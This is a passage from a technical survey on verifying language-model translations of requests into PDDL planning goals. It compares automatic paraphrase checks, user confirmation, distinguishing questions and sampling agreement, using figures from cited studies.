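To catch a dropped condition, the check has to compare the goal with the original request. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) do this in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* for assertions about Java programs, which are formal statements of what should be true after a piece of code has run. In their tool, Monty, a language model describes the formal assertion in English. A model then lists the clauses of the description and the original sentence, checks whether each has a counterpart on the other side, and gives a score from −1 (serious contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). Monty averages eight scores and rejects an assertion whose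 average is below 0.6.

Error A should lower the score, because the paraphrase leaves out the clause "keep the red one on the table". Comparing in the other direction should expose an added condition. Error B would probably pass, because the researchers designed the check to tolerate details that the original sentence leaves open, such as which box.

The clause check also depends on the description, because it can't detect a fault in a detail that the description leaves out. In one of their examples, a candidate assertion for a sentence about adding an element to a list crashed if the element was null. Its description covered only whether the stored element "equals the inserted element", and the candidate scored a perfect 1. A candidate that didn't compile because of an extra bracket also scored 1. Monty detected both faults by other means.

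On the main set of 416 assertions, with the open-weight model GPT-oss, the check at this threshold accepted 99.2% of the correct candidates, for a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Of the candidates it accepted, 88.1% were correct, but most candidates were correct to begin with. The miss rate, meaning the share of wrong candidates accepted, depends on exactly how many candidates were correct, which the paper does not report. If 85.3% were correct, as among the first candidates for each task, the check let through about 78% of the wrong ones. With a share two points lower or higher, the miss rate would be about 67% or 92%.

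Stronger models do better with the full Monty system than without it. On 96 of the assertions, GPT-5.5's first attempt was wrong 11 times. Monty returned 91 answers, of which 4 were wrong, so the equivalent of the executed-error rate fell from 11.5% to 4.2% of all 96 assertions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of wrong answers only fell from 9 to 7. Not all of this improvement comes from matching clauses, because Monty also generates five candidates, tests them against the program and sometimes asks a simulated user a question. A planning goal has no existing program to test it against, so the testing step does not carry over directly.

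### Letting a model judge the formal text

A simpler option is to skip the paraphrase and ask a model whether the formal text matches the request. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *TEXT2WORLD*, a benchmark for generating PDDL domains. People and a language model independently looked for errors in the actions of domain files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The result is from early 2025 and concerns action definitions, which are harder to judge than goals.

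Newer results from other formal languages are not much more encouraging. The diagnosis step in the round trip starts with a direct judgement, in which the model compares the rule with the first formula. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the error in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed the instruction to check the steps in order and repeated the first round of diagnoses, the share fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. The formulas were the same both times, so the verdict depended mostly on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's diagnoses were spread more evenly, and they matched the annotator's on 7 of the 11 failed rules in the human evaluation.

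Liu and colleagues compared direct judgement with several ways of using a paraphrase in Monty, all with GPT-oss. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a correct assertion scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Method | All assertions | Requests written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the formal text directly | 0.622 | 0.559 |
| Model compares paraphrase and request as a whole | 0.610 | 0.596 |
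| Inference model compares them in both directions | 0.608 | 0.737 |
| Clause by clause, without program context | 0.618 | 0.636 |
| Clause by clause, with program context | 0.659 | 0.664 |

None of these separates right from wrong well. The inference model did best on the requests written by a person, but there were only 39. Overall, matching clauses was no better than direct judgement until the model also received the program context, such as the documentation of the methods involved. The direct judge had that context too, so the fairest comparison gives the paraphrase a small advantage, 0.659 against 0.622. For PDDL, the closest equivalent is a description of each predicate and action, which a template system needs anyway.

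## Asking the user to confirm the paraphrase

The best reason to ask the user to confirm the paraphrase is that the automatic comparisons would probably miss error B. The system then executes the goal only if the user confirms.

A yes is only worth something if the user has done some work. They have to read the paraphrase, recall the request, notice any difference between the two, and be willing to object. The two errors make different demands at each step:

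| | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | book-a is in blue-box, and book-b is in blue-box. | book-a is in white-box, book-b is in white-box, and red-book is on the table. |
| Read | Short and easy | Longer, and the user must know which box "white-box" is |
| Recall | That they mentioned the red book | Which box they had in mind, which they never said |
| Notice | A missing condition | A wrong word |
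| Object | The red book may seem too obvious to mention | The user has to correct a goal that fits their own words |

Error A is probably harder to notice. Its paraphrase contains only things the user wants, so a user who checks it phrase by phrase finds nothing wrong. To find the error, they have to check that each part of the request appears in the paraphrase. They may also assume that anything the paraphrase doesn't mention will stay where it is, although the robot has to move the red book to reach book-a.

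Error B is easy to see if the objects in the PDDL file have descriptive names. If the file calls the boxes box-1 and box-2, the paraphrase is accurate, but the user can't tell which box it refers to.

### What people overlook in a specification

Researchers often describe logical specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone except the papers' own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran a test.

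The 62 participants looked at maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Each map came with a specification in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities such as positions may change over time. Each participant judged 30 of these pairs, drawn at random from a set of 60, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins (valid), no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses. They also rated their confidence. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, decision trees or indented English text, and participants earned more for correct answers.

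On average, they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than incorrectly, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept a specification whether or not it is valid. They suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

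Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence gave almost no warning of errors. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Adding "Are you sure?" to a confirmation prompt would therefore probably not help much.

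English text didn't help significantly either, although participants preferred it to the other formats. The text replaced each symbol with words but kept the formula's structure, much as a template paraphrase does, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem.

The 45% does not measure how well confirmation works, because participants had to work out whether every plan permitted by a specification would win a game. Comparing a sentence with their own request should be easier. The specifications also had 17 to 49 symbols and described movement over time, while the robot's goal is a list of two or three facts.

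The direction of the mistakes is more likely to carry over, because a specification that allows both wins and losses resembles error A, which lets the red book end up on the table or in a box. In both cases, a reader who checks only whether the text allows the desired outcome will find that it does.

### Reading formulas and writing them

People do better when they only have to say what a formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students on a logic course and researchers with prior exposure to linear temporal logic. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

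| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Every group did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which supports asking users to review a goal instead of writing one. But all of these readers had studied or used the logic, and they still got between one in seven and one in four formulas wrong.

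An English paraphrase would not prevent some of their misreadings. For example, in this logic, the formula for "Red is on until Green is on" requires Green to come on at some point and allows Red to stay on afterwards. About half of the 2021 students missed the first rule at least once, and others thought Red had to go off. The English word "until" doesn't settle either point. Plain PDDL goals have no "until", so this is mainly a problem for systems that translate requests into temporal logic.

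Two other mistakes are more relevant to PDDL. Eight answers described a formula as "Red blinks forever", although the formula also allows Red never to come on. Greenman and colleagues interpret this as a kind of confirmation bias. When writing formulas, some students also assumed that a light or a door stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change. A user who makes the same assumption when reading the paraphrase for error A will think the red book is safe.

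### A closer comparison: translations that the user can't read

Like someone who sends a message in a language they don't know, a user who doesn't know PDDL understands the original but needs help to check the translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied this problem with 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish.

Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten in need of review. Participants first decided without help whether each translation was safe to share, and then decided again with one of four aids. From the published accuracies we can calculate miss rates (bad translations accepted) and false-alarm rates (good translations rejected):

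| What participants saw | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish only | 49% | 27% |
| With errors highlighted in the Spanish | 45% | 25% |
| With a language model's assessment | 32% | 29% |
| With a back-translation | 38% | 20% |
| With a table of questions and answers | 31% | 15% |

The back-translation helped overall, but it misled some people, and those who used it still accepted more than a third of the bad translations. In 180 judgements of bad translations, they accepted 89 without help. After reading the back-translation, they rejected 37 of these but accepted 16 that they had previously rejected, which left 68 accepted.

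*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people produced translations from English into Czech and Estonian. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the result but did not improve it. Asking a robot's user to confirm a paraphrase could likewise make them trust a wrong goal more.

The 38% is the closest available substitute for a miss rate on PDDL paraphrases, but it could be too high or too low. Misses should be rarer with PDDL paraphrases because users who wrote the request know what they meant, two or three facts are easier to check than a health notice, and a template avoids the mistakes that a translation system can introduce when translating back.

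On the other hand, judging translations was the participants' only task, half of the translations were bad, and the most accurate participants earned a bonus. Few users will check a robot's paraphrase so carefully. Also, six of the ten bad translations changed the content and only two left something out, so the average reflects errors like B more than errors like A.

Studies of database queries are less useful for estimating a miss rate. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people tried to correct machine-written queries that were all wrong. They fixed 56% with a step-by-step explanation in English and 55% by editing the query directly. The explanation made no significant difference, though most participants thought it helped them find the mistakes. The experiment measured repairs, so a participant who noticed an error but couldn't fix it counted as a failure.

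*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports on 20 people who could read the query language SQL. They finished 31% faster when a language model wrote the queries, but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% when they wrote the queries by hand. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They checked SQL rather than a paraphrase, so the result mainly shows that people who know the formal language don't always check it well.

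### Keeping the request in view

The simplest way to help users remember what they asked for is to show the original request next to the paraphrase. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, for AI agents that ask for permission before they act. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a permitted recipient a file that looks harmless but contains the raw invoices.

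Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. There were four interfaces, with 20 people per interface:

| What the reviewer saw | Violating actions approved | Legitimate actions rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 10% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 s |
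| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one sentence | 24% | 14% | 33 s |

The third interface added the instructions and the log together, so the study can't show how much the instructions alone contributed. The benefit of the consequence sentence is uncertain, because its effect after adjustment could plausibly range from 20 points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. Each step up also slightly reduced the number of legitimate approvals.

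A planning goal needs no log of earlier steps, so showing the request takes almost no effort. This helps with error A because it puts the words "keep the red one on the table" on the screen. It does little for error B because the user didn't specify which box in the request.

Users must still be willing to reject a wrong paraphrase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to get their own task done and supervise the agent at the same time. Rejecting the paraphrase delays the task, and the user may have to rephrase the request. Rejecting it would be easier if the user could correct only the wrong part, for example by choosing another box from a list.

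### Making a missing condition visible

The question table in the translation study does part of the comparison for the user. A language model writes questions about the original sentence and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. The interface shows matching answers in orange and different ones in blue. For error A, a table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the request | Answer from the paraphrase |
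|---|---|---|
| Which books go in the box? | All except the red one | book-a and book-b |
| Where does the red book stay? | On the table | Not stated |

The omission shows up as a difference in the second row only because the questions come from the request. To expose an added condition, the system would also need questions based on the paraphrase.

Participants with the question tables had the lowest miss and false-alarm rates, but this group was already more accurate before it saw the tables. Its overall accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the back-translation group, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant. The tables may be better for catching omissions, but the study had too few omissions to tell.

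Giving people a verdict worked less well. With the language model's assessment, they caught about as many bad translations as with the tables, but rejected almost twice as many good ones. The error highlights did not significantly improve results. Some participants complained that the highlights marked Spanish words without explaining what the words meant, and highlighting part of a PDDL formula would have the same drawback. Highlighting "white-box" in the English paraphrase would make more sense, since the request never mentions the colour.

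A simpler remedy for omissions is to list what the goal leaves open, as in the line "No condition on red-book" from the previous section, but none of these studies tested such a list. It would have to be selective, because in a house with 200 objects, nearly every goal leaves most of them unconstrained, and a user would soon stop reading a list of 198 names.

Siu and colleagues suggest countering the bias towards yes by offering several specifications and asking which is valid, but they did not test this. For error A, the user could choose between a paraphrase that mentions the red book and one that doesn't, which makes the omission hard to overlook. However, the system must first generate the correct alternative. If both options name the white box, choosing between them won't correct error B.

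Training has had mixed results. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) repeated the game experiment with 55 people, who each judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw example routes before they answered, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". One of these groups also learned whether each route met the specification. A third group answered without having to draw routes.

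| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 min |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

The examples roughly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. This time, there was no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias may depend on the details of the task. But when a specification was invalid, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They understood the rules well enough to find routes that worked but did not see that others could fail.

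One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to lose. For the paraphrase of error A, a user would ask what such a robot could do wrong while still putting both books in the blue box. It could also put the red book there. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, but their experiment covered a single session and did not teach this method.

### When nearly every paraphrase is correct

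In the translation and agent studies, half of the items were wrong. If 5% of a robot's goals are wrong, its user sees 19 correct paraphrases for every wrong one, and at 1% they see 99. Clicking yes without reading is then usually harmless, so users can easily get into the habit.

There is some evidence from AI agents that asking users for approval can fail as a check. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who get used to the prompts stop examining them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, agents' actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.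 In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

The Singapore report also cites more encouraging measurements by Anthropic, which suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may be moving their attention from the prompts to the work. Interrupting is a weaker safeguard when a robot can finish a wrong task before anyone notices.

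None of these sources measures how much detection falls as wrong paraphrases become rare, but a simple model shows why it matters. Let *r* be the share of paraphrases that the user actually reads, and *d* the share of wrong goals that they catch when they read. If they approve everything they don't read, then

executed-error rate = *p* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

The following figures are illustrative. They take *p* as 5% and borrow the back-translation group's detection rate of 62% and false-alarm rate of 19.5%:

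| Per 1,000 requests | User reads every paraphrase | User reads one in three |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong goals caught | 62% | 21% |
| Wrong goals executed | 19 | 40 |
| Executed-error rate | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Correct goals sent back | 185 | 62 |

A user who reads only one in three prompts raises fewer false alarms and so is interrupted less, but the check removes only about 10 of the 50 wrong goals. The user still has to answer all 1,000 prompts.

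Better translators could make users more likely to confirm paraphrases without reading them. Suppose that *p* falls from 5% to 1%, and the user goes from reading every paraphrase to reading one in three because they are now almost always right. The number of wrong goals executed per 1,000 requests would fall from 19 to 8, but it would fall to 4 if the user still read every paraphrase. Asking for confirmation only when there is some reason to doubt the translation would save effort and might keep the user's attention, but the system would then execute every wrong goal that raised no doubt.

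## Asking questions that separate the possible goals

A confirmation prompt shows the user the whole goal and leaves them to find the mistake, while a question can focus on the one point where the goal may be wrong. A user who would not notice that a paraphrase leaves out the red book can still easily answer "Would it be fine if the red book ended up in the box?"

The system can produce three kinds of question:

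| Kind | Example | Where the question comes from | What the system does with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free question | "Is there anything I should know about the red book?" | A language model decides what to ask | The model rewrites the goal |
| Fragment choice | "Does 'the box' mean the blue box or the white box?" | A list of possible translations of one phrase | It changes the translation of that phrase |
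| Distinguishing question | "Would it be fine if the red book ended up in the box?" | A comparison of two complete goals | It discards every goal that disagrees with the answer |

### Free questions

A model needs only a prompt to ask free-form questions, but it has to detect that something is missing. GPT-3.5 asked about the missing oranges only after Xie and colleagues told it to ask, and some newer models are no more likely to ask questions.

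In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested four models on PDDL problems from five standard domains. Each problem had two to six goal conditions, and they hid at least one from the model. The model also received the plan that the user expected, which was based on partly false beliefs about the starting state. When the prompt asked for the user's full goal, none of the models asked a question first.

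The researchers then instructed three of the models to ask. Gemma asked 2 questions on average, Qwen 4 and Mistral 6. Another language model, which knew the full goal, answered in the user's place. The table shows how often the two stronger models found the complete goal and added nothing to it:

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
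| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Gemma improved a lot on stacking blocks and hardly changed elsewhere, while Qwen got worse in four of the five domains. This is surprising because the simulated user often simply listed the goal conditions, though it sometimes made false statements. The share of answers that added unwanted conditions also rose, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

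Both are fairly small models, and a larger one might make better use of the answers. But the reply to a free-form question is also in natural language, so the model must translate it too and can make a new mistake.

### Missing facts are a different problem

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) also tested questions about PDDL problems, but it hid part of the starting state and gave the model the complete goal. In some of its block-stacking problems, one more fact, such as whether block d is on block b, determines which plan is shortest. The model had to pick the question about that fact from a list of at least 25 options, or say that it needed no question. The best model chose correctly 47% of the time. A plain breadth-first search limited to ten steps was correct 94% of the time, which is a good reason to compute questions where possible.

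A robot can often discover a missing fact by looking, such as whether the red book lies on book-a, but a camera can't show which box the user has in mind. Wrong guesses about facts also tend to cause errors when the robot acts on them, but guessing the wrong box produces no error message. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote guesses about unseen rooms into PDDL files and treated statistics such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8" almost as facts. When a guess was wrong, an action failed and the model planned again.

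So QuestBench's 47% is weak evidence of how well models ask about goals. Its results on overconfidence are more relevant. In a separate test, models could answer "not sure", which was the right answer for 41.8% of the planning problems. Three leading models of the time gave that answer in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

### Choosing the meaning of one phrase

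Offering the user a choice between translations of a phrase requires less from the model. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool of this kind for linear temporal logic. The language model returns the complete formula and a list that pairs phrases from the request with parts of the formula. The tool runs the model several times and shows the alternative translations of a phrase in a drop-down menu. The user can pick one, edit it, delete it or add a new pair, and the model then translates the whole request again with those pairs in its prompt.

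One of their test sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool required b to hold exactly two steps later, but the intended meaning was that b holds either immediately or one step later. Correcting the formula for the second half of the sentence was enough to fix the translation.

Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. Codex, an OpenAI model from that period, translated 16 of them correctly on the first try. After at most three rounds of corrections, 31 translations were right. The 15 repaired translations took 1.86 rounds on average. The researchers had the experts' intended formulas available when they made these corrections, so the result shows that correcting fragments is a convenient way to fix a formula, but not that users would notice which fragment is wrong.

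For the household robot, the list might pair "the box" with `white-box` and offer `blue-box` as an alternative, which would expose error B. Error A would be visible because the phrase "keep the red one on the table" would have no PDDL beside it. A user who can't read PDDL would need template wording in place of the formulas.

### Finding a state that separates two goals

To ask a distinguishing question about two candidate goals, *g* and *h*, the system needs a reachable state that satisfies one but not the other. It can search for such a state by giving a planner the goal `(and g (not h))`. If the planner finds a plan, the plan's last state satisfies *g* but not *h*. Otherwise, the system tries `(and h (not g))`.

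Take error A as *g* and the intended goal as *h*. Error A already requires book-a and book-b to be in the blue box, so the intended goal can fail only on the red book, and the combined goal simplifies to this:

```
(:goal (and (in book-a blue-box) (in book-b blue-box)
            (not (on-table red-book))))
```

The shortest plans have six steps and leave the red book in one of the boxes. The system asks the user whether that would be acceptable and discards error A if the user says no. The question explicitly describes an unwanted outcome that the paraphrase of error A merely fails to rule out.

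The search in the other direction finds no plan, because every state that satisfies the intended goal also satisfies error A. If both searches had ended without a plan, the two goals would be equivalent, and no question could separate them. This tests equivalence exactly as we defined it, with object names kept fixed, and needs no hand-written rules for each domain. However, the planner has to search exhaustively to prove that no reachable state satisfies one goal but not the other, and this can take too long in a large problem.

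Error B and the intended goal have no states in common, so any state that satisfies one of them can be used to tell them apart. The system could ask whether the books may end up in the white box, but "Which box?" is more natural and also works when there are more than two boxes. A book can be in only one box at a time, so each yes-or-no question about a state tests only one box, and with eight boxes the system might need seven questions.

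### Which question to ask first

With more than two candidates, some questions are more useful than others. Suppose the system has translated the request ten times and obtained four different goals:

| Goal | Where book-a and book-b go | Red book | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Blue box | On the table | 0.4 |
| Error A | Blue box | Anywhere | 0.2 |
| Error B | White box | On the table | 0.3 |
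| Both errors | White box | Anywhere | 0.1 |

A goal's weight is the share of translations that gave that goal. We assume here that the weight is also the probability that the user wants the goal, and that the user answers correctly. Without asking a question, the system would execute the goal with the highest weight and be wrong 60% of the time.

A good question splits the total weight as evenly as possible, because either answer then eliminates a lot. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score a question by dividing the number of candidates on the smaller side by the number on the larger side. The table uses weights instead of numbers:

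| Would this be acceptable? | Weight of the goals that say yes | Score | Wrong after one question | Average questions to find the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both books in the blue box, the red one on the table | 0.6 | 0.67 | 30% | 2.0 |
| All three books in the blue box | 0.2 | 0.25 | 40% | 2.2 |
| All three books in the white box | 0.1 | 0.11 | 50% | 2.5 |

The system first asks which box the user means. Whatever the answer, a second question about the red book leaves only one possible goal. Starting with either of the other questions takes slightly longer on average and leads to more mistakes if the system stops after one question.

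### How well people answer

The best evidence from real users comes from code generation, where a test is used in place of a state. Suppose a programmer asks for the elements that two lists share (an example from *Intent Formalization*, 2026), and the candidate programs handle duplicates differently. The tool shows an input and a possible output with duplicates, and asks whether that output is right. If the programmer says no, the tool removes the programs that keep duplicates.

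Fakhoury and colleagues tested their tool, TiCoder, with 15 programmers. In each task, participants had to identify the one correct program among five candidates. They did one task without questions, one where they first judged two tests as pass or fail, and one where they supplied the expected output of each test.

| | No questions | Judge the output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
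| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Self-reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging outputs cut the error rate from 60% to 16%. The 64% for supplying outputs was not significantly better than the result without questions. The questions also didn't significantly change how long people took, probably because they left fewer programs to read. A robot's user has no programs to read, so the questions would not save them time in this way.

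One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, every participant who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, the proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them. Judging an outcome seems easier than predicting one, which supports asking people about states, but they may still accept a wrong state if it is plausible.

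Clarifying what a user wants a program to do takes few questions. TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the user's intent. In later experiments by Fakhoury and colleagues, answers from a simulated user who was always correct raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points within five questions.

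### Starting from every possible goal

TiCoder and the example with four goals both start from a handful of candidates, and the right one may be missing. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start from every formula up to a given size. They use LTLf, a temporal logic for sequences of events that end, so the user judges a whole sequence of events and not a final state. Their algorithm works like this:

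1. The user labels ten sequences as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all formulas that agree with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and looks for a sequence on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise, the user labels that sequence, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
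5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no rival can be told apart from the hypothesis.

Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, any sequence of events was possible. The other 16 belonged to simulated environments, such as an office or a taxi service, that allow only some sequences. The program found a formula equivalent to the target in every run, sometimes starting from millions of candidates. On average, it needed 6.2 questions beyond the first ten for the unrestricted targets and 2.5 for those in the environments.

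Considering only what can happen also removes many differences that don't matter. In the taxi environment, "reach the goal" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the goal" are equivalent, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. In the environments, the program discarded about 300 such rivals per run without asking about them. Considering only reachable states has the same effect on PDDL goals.

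The program could also ask for hints, such as whether something required is missing or happens in the wrong order. When it used correct hints to narrow the search, the total number of questions fell by 10% for unrestricted targets and 16% in the environments. When it used incorrect hints in the same way, it found the target in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in the environments. Hints that only changed the order in which it considered rivals were safe even when wrong.

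Choosing rivals whose questions split the candidates evenly saved at most 3% of the questions. The order mattered more when the program stopped after comparing the hypothesis with its three top-ranked rivals. In the environments, this shortcut found the target in 64 of 80 runs with the even-split order and in 40 with the smallest-formula-first order. Across all the orders tested, 60 random sequences per run exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas.

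A simulated teacher gave all the answers by evaluating the target formula, so it made none of the errors a person might make by misreading a sequence, getting bored or changing their mind. A single wrong answer would remove the right formula, because the program permanently removes every formula that disagrees with a label. Roy and Huang leave human users and unreliable labels to future work. The program was also given the size of the target formula to within one symbol.

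A real user would probably not answer a dozen questions to have some books put away. Even this small task allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 goals if each of the three books can either have no condition or have to be on the table, in the blue box or in the white box. If all 64 were equally likely, the system would need at least six yes-or-no questions on average to find the right one. The request makes most of these goals implausible, so the system needs far fewer questions if it starts from translations of the request, but then the right goal may not be among the candidates.

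### A confident error raises no question

All three kinds of question depend on the system detecting some uncertainty. Distinguishing questions need a second candidate, fragment choices need an alternative translation of the phrase, and free questions need a model that detects a gap. If every candidate puts the books in the white box, the user never gets a question about the box. The experiment with TiCoder doesn't measure this problem, because the correct program was always among the five candidates.

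Questions can even make a wrong goal look confirmed. Suppose the user wants the white box, but the system's only candidates are the earlier example's intended goal and its error A, which both name the blue box. The system asks whether all three books may end up in the blue box. The user says no because it is the wrong box, but the system concludes that the red book must stay on the table. It discards error A and executes the other goal, which is also wrong. The system can catch this mistake by asking what was wrong with the state, or by also asking about a state that satisfies the remaining goal before executing it.

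Balyo and colleagues found that telling the model it may decline a request helps only in part. The system could also create rival goals by rule. If the request says "the box" and the domain has two boxes, the system could add a copy of the goal with the other box. If the request mentions a red book that is missing from the goal, it could add a rival with a condition on that book. These two rules would catch errors A and B even when every translation agrees. The studies above didn't test such rules, which would also raise many needless questions, because people often say "the box" when it is obvious which one they mean.

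### What needless questions cost

A needless distinguishing question takes up the user's time, and a wrong answer can make the system discard the correct goal and execute another one. A confirmation prompt doesn't carry this risk when the goal is correct, because if the user wrongly rejects the paraphrase, the system only sends the goal back.

Suppose that the system has the right alternative for half of its wrong goals, asks a needless question about 10% of its correct goals, and gets the right answer 95% of the time. Suppose also that each wrong answer leads to a wrong goal being executed. These figures are invented, but they show how the balance changes as translators improve:

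| Per 1,000 requests | 5% of translations wrong | 1% of translations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals without questions | 50 | 10 |
| Questions asked | 120 | 104 |
| Wrong goals that remain | 26 | 5 |
| Correct goals replaced by wrong ones | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong goals executed | 31 | 10 |

With the weaker translator, questions prevent 19 wrong goals. With the better one, they prevent about five and cause about five, so the user answers 104 questions with no net benefit. If users answered correctly 99% of the time, the better translator's total number of wrong goals would fall to 6.

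Users therefore need a way to say that they aren't sure. Fakhoury and colleagues consider the option to skip a question essential, since skipping doesn't remove any candidates. The wording matters too, because users might carelessly say yes to a question that describes the positions of three books, but "Which box?" is hard to get wrong.

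## Sampling several translations and measuring agreement

A distinguishing question needs at least two candidate goals, and the simplest way to get them is to have the model translate the same request several times. Measuring how far the translations agree is also a check by itself. This check takes computing time but no effort from the user, unless the system asks a question.

### From ten translations to one number

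The procedure has five steps:

1. The model translates the request *k* times.
2. The system discards every translation that the parser or the domain check rejects.
3. It sorts the remaining goals into groups of equivalent goals.
4. It takes a goal from the largest group as its answer.
5. It sets the uncertainty to one minus the largest group's share of the *k* translations.

The share in step 5 has to be calculated from all the translations, including the discarded ones. If four out of ten are invalid and the other six agree, the uncertainty is 0.4. Dividing by the six valid ones would give 0, even though the model had trouble with the request. Wang and colleagues, who use this score for temporal logic, get the same result by treating each invalid formula as a separate group. They draw five translations, so the score usually has only five possible values, from 0 to 0.8.

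Step 1 needs some randomness in the model's output, which a setting called temperature controls. Balyo and colleagues note that repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, because the way the provider batches requests has small numerical effects. Those differences are too haphazard to rely on, and studies of agreement typically set the temperature to 0.7 or 1.

There are other ways to calculate agreement from the groups. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts how often pairs of translations match, and several studies of code use entropy, which is zero for a single group and rises as the translations spread over more groups. If ten translations split seven to three, the largest share is 70%, 53% of the pairs match, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. All three measures give their best score when every translation is equivalent, even if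 the translated goal is wrong.

### Grouping by meaning

Here is another way to write the goal that the household robot's user has in mind:

```
(:goal (and (on-table red-book) (hand-empty)
            (forall (?b - book)
              (or (= ?b red-book) (in ?b blue-box)))))
```

The original version lists book-a and book-b separately. This one requires every book except the red one to be in the blue box, which is equivalent because there are only three books. It also requires an empty hand, but this is redundant because the other conditions already place all three books elsewhere.

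Comparing the text would put these two goals in different groups. Ten correct translations written in ten different ways would then have an uncertainty of 0.9. The two planner searches described in the previous section put the two goals in the same group.

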